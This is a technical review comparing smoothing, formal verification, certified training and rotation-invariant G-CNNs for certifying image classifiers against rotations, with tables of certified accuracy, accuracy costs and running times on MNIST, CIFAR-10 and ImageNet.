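### Smoothing and verification on the same rotations

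Li and colleagues compared TSS with an earlier smoothing method and three verifiers. They ran DeepG and an interval verifier themselves and took the figures for the smoothing method and the third verifier from the original papers. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° | ImageNet, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSS (smoothing) | 97.4 | 70.6 | 63.6 | 30.4 |
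| DistSPT (earlier smoothing) | 82 | 37 | 22 | 16, random attacks only |
| DeepG (linear bounds) | at most 85.8 | 62.5 | 10.6 | – |
| Interval bounds | at most 6.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Semantify-NN (linear bounds) | at most 92.5 | – | at most 49.4 | – |

The Semantify-NN entries are calculated upper limits, because Mohapatra and colleagues published only an average certified angle (46.24° on MNIST). If a share s of the images had certificates for 50° or more, the average would be at least 50s, so s is at most 46.24/50, or 92.48%. The true share could be much lower. The MNIST limits for DeepG and interval bounds come from tests at ±30°. Any certificate for ±50° also covers ±30°, so the share certified at ±50° can't be higher than the share certified at ±30°.

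DeepG's drop from 62.5% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10 may be due to the network. Li and colleagues used the network supplied with DeepG, and DeepG's own CIFAR-10 tests only covered rotations up to ±10°. Their comparison also does not show how fast DeepG can be, because they adjusted its settings so that it took about 1,000 seconds per image.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The next table compares results for CIFAR-10 rotations within ±10°. "Ordinary" is the clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) of the same architecture without noise or certified training.

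| Method | Network | Ordinary (%) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Test images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSS | ResNet-110 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 500 | 52.8 (T4) |
| Super-DeepG | Five layers, trained against noise | 83.7 | 74 | 65 | 100 | 1.90 (V100) |
| FGV | Five layers, certified training | 83.7 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 10,000 | 1.04 (V100) |

TSS started from a better classifier and certified 85% of the images that it labeled correctly, compared with 88% for Super-DeepG and 79% for FGV, so these figures do not show that smoothing gives stronger proofs. The gap between 70.6% and 65% could also be due to chance, because the margins of error are about 4 percentage points for 500 images and 9 for 100. DeepG's 62.5% in the first table can't come from the full set of 500 images, because 62.5% of 500 is not a whole number.

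The running times are also hard to compare because the networks and graphics cards differ. Based on the published layer sizes, one pass through the five-layer network takes about 8 million multiplications, while one through a ResNet-110 takes about 255 million. That gap alone could account for the 28-fold difference in time between TSS and Super-DeepG.

Certificates from TSS apply to the vote and have up to a 0.1% chance of failing, while those from the verifiers apply to the network itself.

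### What invariance does to accuracy

An invariant classifier cannot use orientation as evidence. In many typefaces, a 6 turned by 180° is a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label. If 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the test images, the classifier mislabels at least half of these digits, and its error is at least 10%.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* tests this on printed digits, with a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. The network did slightly better than the 10% limit, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, but the invariant network still did worse than an ordinary one. A mirror image of a 2 can look like a 5, and a 4 can look like a 7 after a quarter turn and a reflection.

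Certificates for ±30° avoid the conflict because no rotation in that range turns a 6 into a 9. Some architectures avoid it by relaxing the symmetry. *RECON* (2025) groups inputs by their invariant features and learns the usual orientations of each group separately, which keeps 6 and 9 distinct. The networks in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) learn how much symmetry each layer should have. They consistently beat fully equivariant networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where most photographs are upright. However, the invariance proof does not cover rotations that such a network has learned to distinguish.

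Exact invariance reduces accuracy only slightly when orientation is weak evidence of the label. On upright MNIST digits, Edixhoven and colleagues found that exactly invariant networks were 0.65 to 0.91 points less accurate than approximately invariant ones, averaged over 100 training runs. On randomly rotated digits, where orientation is unrelated to the label, exact invariance did not reduce accuracy.

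G-CNNs are often more accurate than ordinary networks. In tests by Edixhoven and colleagues, an exactly invariant network beat an ordinary one by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. They suggest that other features of G-CNNs may explain part of such gains.

### What smoothing does to accuracy

A smoothed classifier must recognize randomly altered copies of an image, so its loss of accuracy depends on how much of the image the alterations hide. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each row of the table, which gives each classifier's clean accuracy in per cent.

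| Change to certify | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 88.6 | 74.4 |
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.8 | 72.2 |
| Shift, up to 20 or 100 pixels | 87.0 | 73.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.2 | 59.2 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 79.8 | 50.8 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 82.6 | 46.2 |

Random shifts and brightness changes lower accuracy by about 2 points at most. Blur lowers it much more because it removes detail. For rotation and scaling, TSS adds pixel noise, which is probably the main cause of the accuracy loss. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 for rotation and 0.12 for scaling, and accuracy was lower for scaling. On ImageNet, they used 0.5 for both, and accuracy fell by 24 to 28 points. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier for rotation was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (99.4% versus 98.6%).

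### What training for verification does to accuracy

Yang and colleagues trained the same five-layer CIFAR-10 network in four ways and used FGV to check each version's robustness to rotations within ±10°. All four training sets included rotated images.

| Training | Clean (%) | Certified by FGV (%) | Seconds per epoch | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 83.7 | 0.04 | 5.13 | 74 |
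| Against pixel noise (PGD) | 76.7 | 38.8 | 7.48 | 83 |
| With interval bounds for pixel noise | 62.2 | 46.4 | 5.44 | 235 |
| Certified geometric training (CGT) | 80.5 | 63.2 | 6.06 | 236 |

CGT therefore lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points compared with ordinary training. The loss was only 0.2 points on MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels. FGV's bounds are very loose on networks without certified training, so the 0.04% in the first row doesn't show that the ordinary network fails under rotation.

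The width of the parameter intervals used in training controls the trade-off between certified and clean accuracy. For rotations within ±2° combined with shear within ±2%, widening the intervals raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.5% to 69.8%. Widening them further lowered both.

On TinyImageNet with rotations within ±5°, replacing a seven-layer network with a larger WideResNet raised clean accuracy from 26.0% to 32.2% and certified accuracy from 13.1% to 17.4%. Each training epoch took twice as long, and training used about eight times as much GPU memory.

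### Where the computation goes

A G-CNN with four orientations has twice as many feature maps as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Every incoming map contributes to every outgoing one, so each layer needs 2 × 2 = 4 times the arithmetic. *GC-LIF* (2026) estimates a factor of 3.93 for a small G-CNN. This overhead applies to every pass, in training and in use. A G-CNN with the same number of maps as the ordinary network needs about the same arithmetic but has a quarter of the parameters.

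Most studies since Cohen and Welling's have compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, which hides this computational overhead. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) recommends reporting parameters, arithmetic and images processed per second together. It also presents equivariant designs that need about as much arithmetic per parameter as ordinary networks.

For CIFAR-10 rotations within ±10°, TSS may need up to 5.6 million passes per image, although early stopping keeps the average time to 52.8 seconds. By comparison, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 9.8 seconds for an ordinary pixel-noise certificate on CIFAR-10.

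*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more copies. But if the votes are unanimous, the extra cost is moderate. When all n copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's share is

$$\alpha^{1/n},$$

where α is the allowed failure probability. Proving a share of 99% takes 688 copies at α = 0.001 and 1,375 at α = 0.000001. A failure probability a thousand times smaller therefore only doubles the number of copies, though divided votes need more.

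Korzh and colleagues timed TSS on 500 ImageNet images, with 1,000 altered copies of each, for combinations of brightness changes, contrast changes and shifts. TSS took 1,500 to 1,675 seconds in total, or about three seconds per image. In use, each prediction made by a vote over 1,000 copies would also take about three seconds.

Verification adds nothing to the cost of a prediction.

### A budget for 1,000 images

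The table estimates the time needed to certify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for rotations from −10° to 10° by multiplying the published average time per image by 1,000. These estimates apply if the classifiers are already trained and the images run one after another on the hardware used for the published results.

| Method | Seconds per image | Total time | Expected certificates with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
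| Exactly invariant G-CNN | No certification step | Prediction time only | None for this range |
| TSS | 52.8 | 14.7 hours | 706 |
| DeepG, on Yang and colleagues' machine | 78.2 | 21.7 hours | 650 |
| Super-DeepG | 1.90 | 32 minutes | 650 |
| FGV on a CGT network | 1.04 | 17 minutes | 632 |

The G-CNN would instead certify about 934 of the images for all four quarter turns. Training adds little to the computation needed for the last row. CGT takes about 12 minutes on an A100 graphics card (120 epochs at 6.06 seconds each), compared with 10 minutes for ordinary training.

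With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, TSS would issue at most one false certificate on average.

A verified network needs one pass per prediction. A G-CNN with the same number of parameters needs about as much arithmetic as four ordinary passes, and a smoothed classifier with 1,000 copies per vote needs 1,000 passes.

The only available ImageNet estimate is for smoothing. TSS took 2,358 seconds per image for ±30°, so 1,000 images would take 27 days. If the time is proportional to the range, ±10° would take about 9 days. This assumption roughly holds on CIFAR-10, where ±10° took 37% as long as ±30°.

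### Guarantees and costs side by side

Accuracy costs are in percentage points, compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar network.

| Guarantee | Scope | Accuracy cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact invariance | All four quarter turns of any image, or every rotation of a point cloud | About 10 on printed digits, a small gain on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Up to 4 times the arithmetic per prediction, nothing per certificate |
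| Smoothing (TSS) | A range of angles around a known image, with 99.9% confidence | None on MNIST, 5–6 on CIFAR-10, 28 on ImageNet | 53 seconds per CIFAR-10 certificate for ±10°, and often 1,000 or more passes per prediction |
| Verification after training against noise | A range of angles around a known image, with no sampling error | 7–12 on CIFAR-10 | 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 certificate for ±10°, one pass per prediction |
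| Verification after certified training | A range of angles around a known image, with no sampling error | 3 on CIFAR-10 | About 1 second per CIFAR-10 certificate for ±10°, one pass per prediction |
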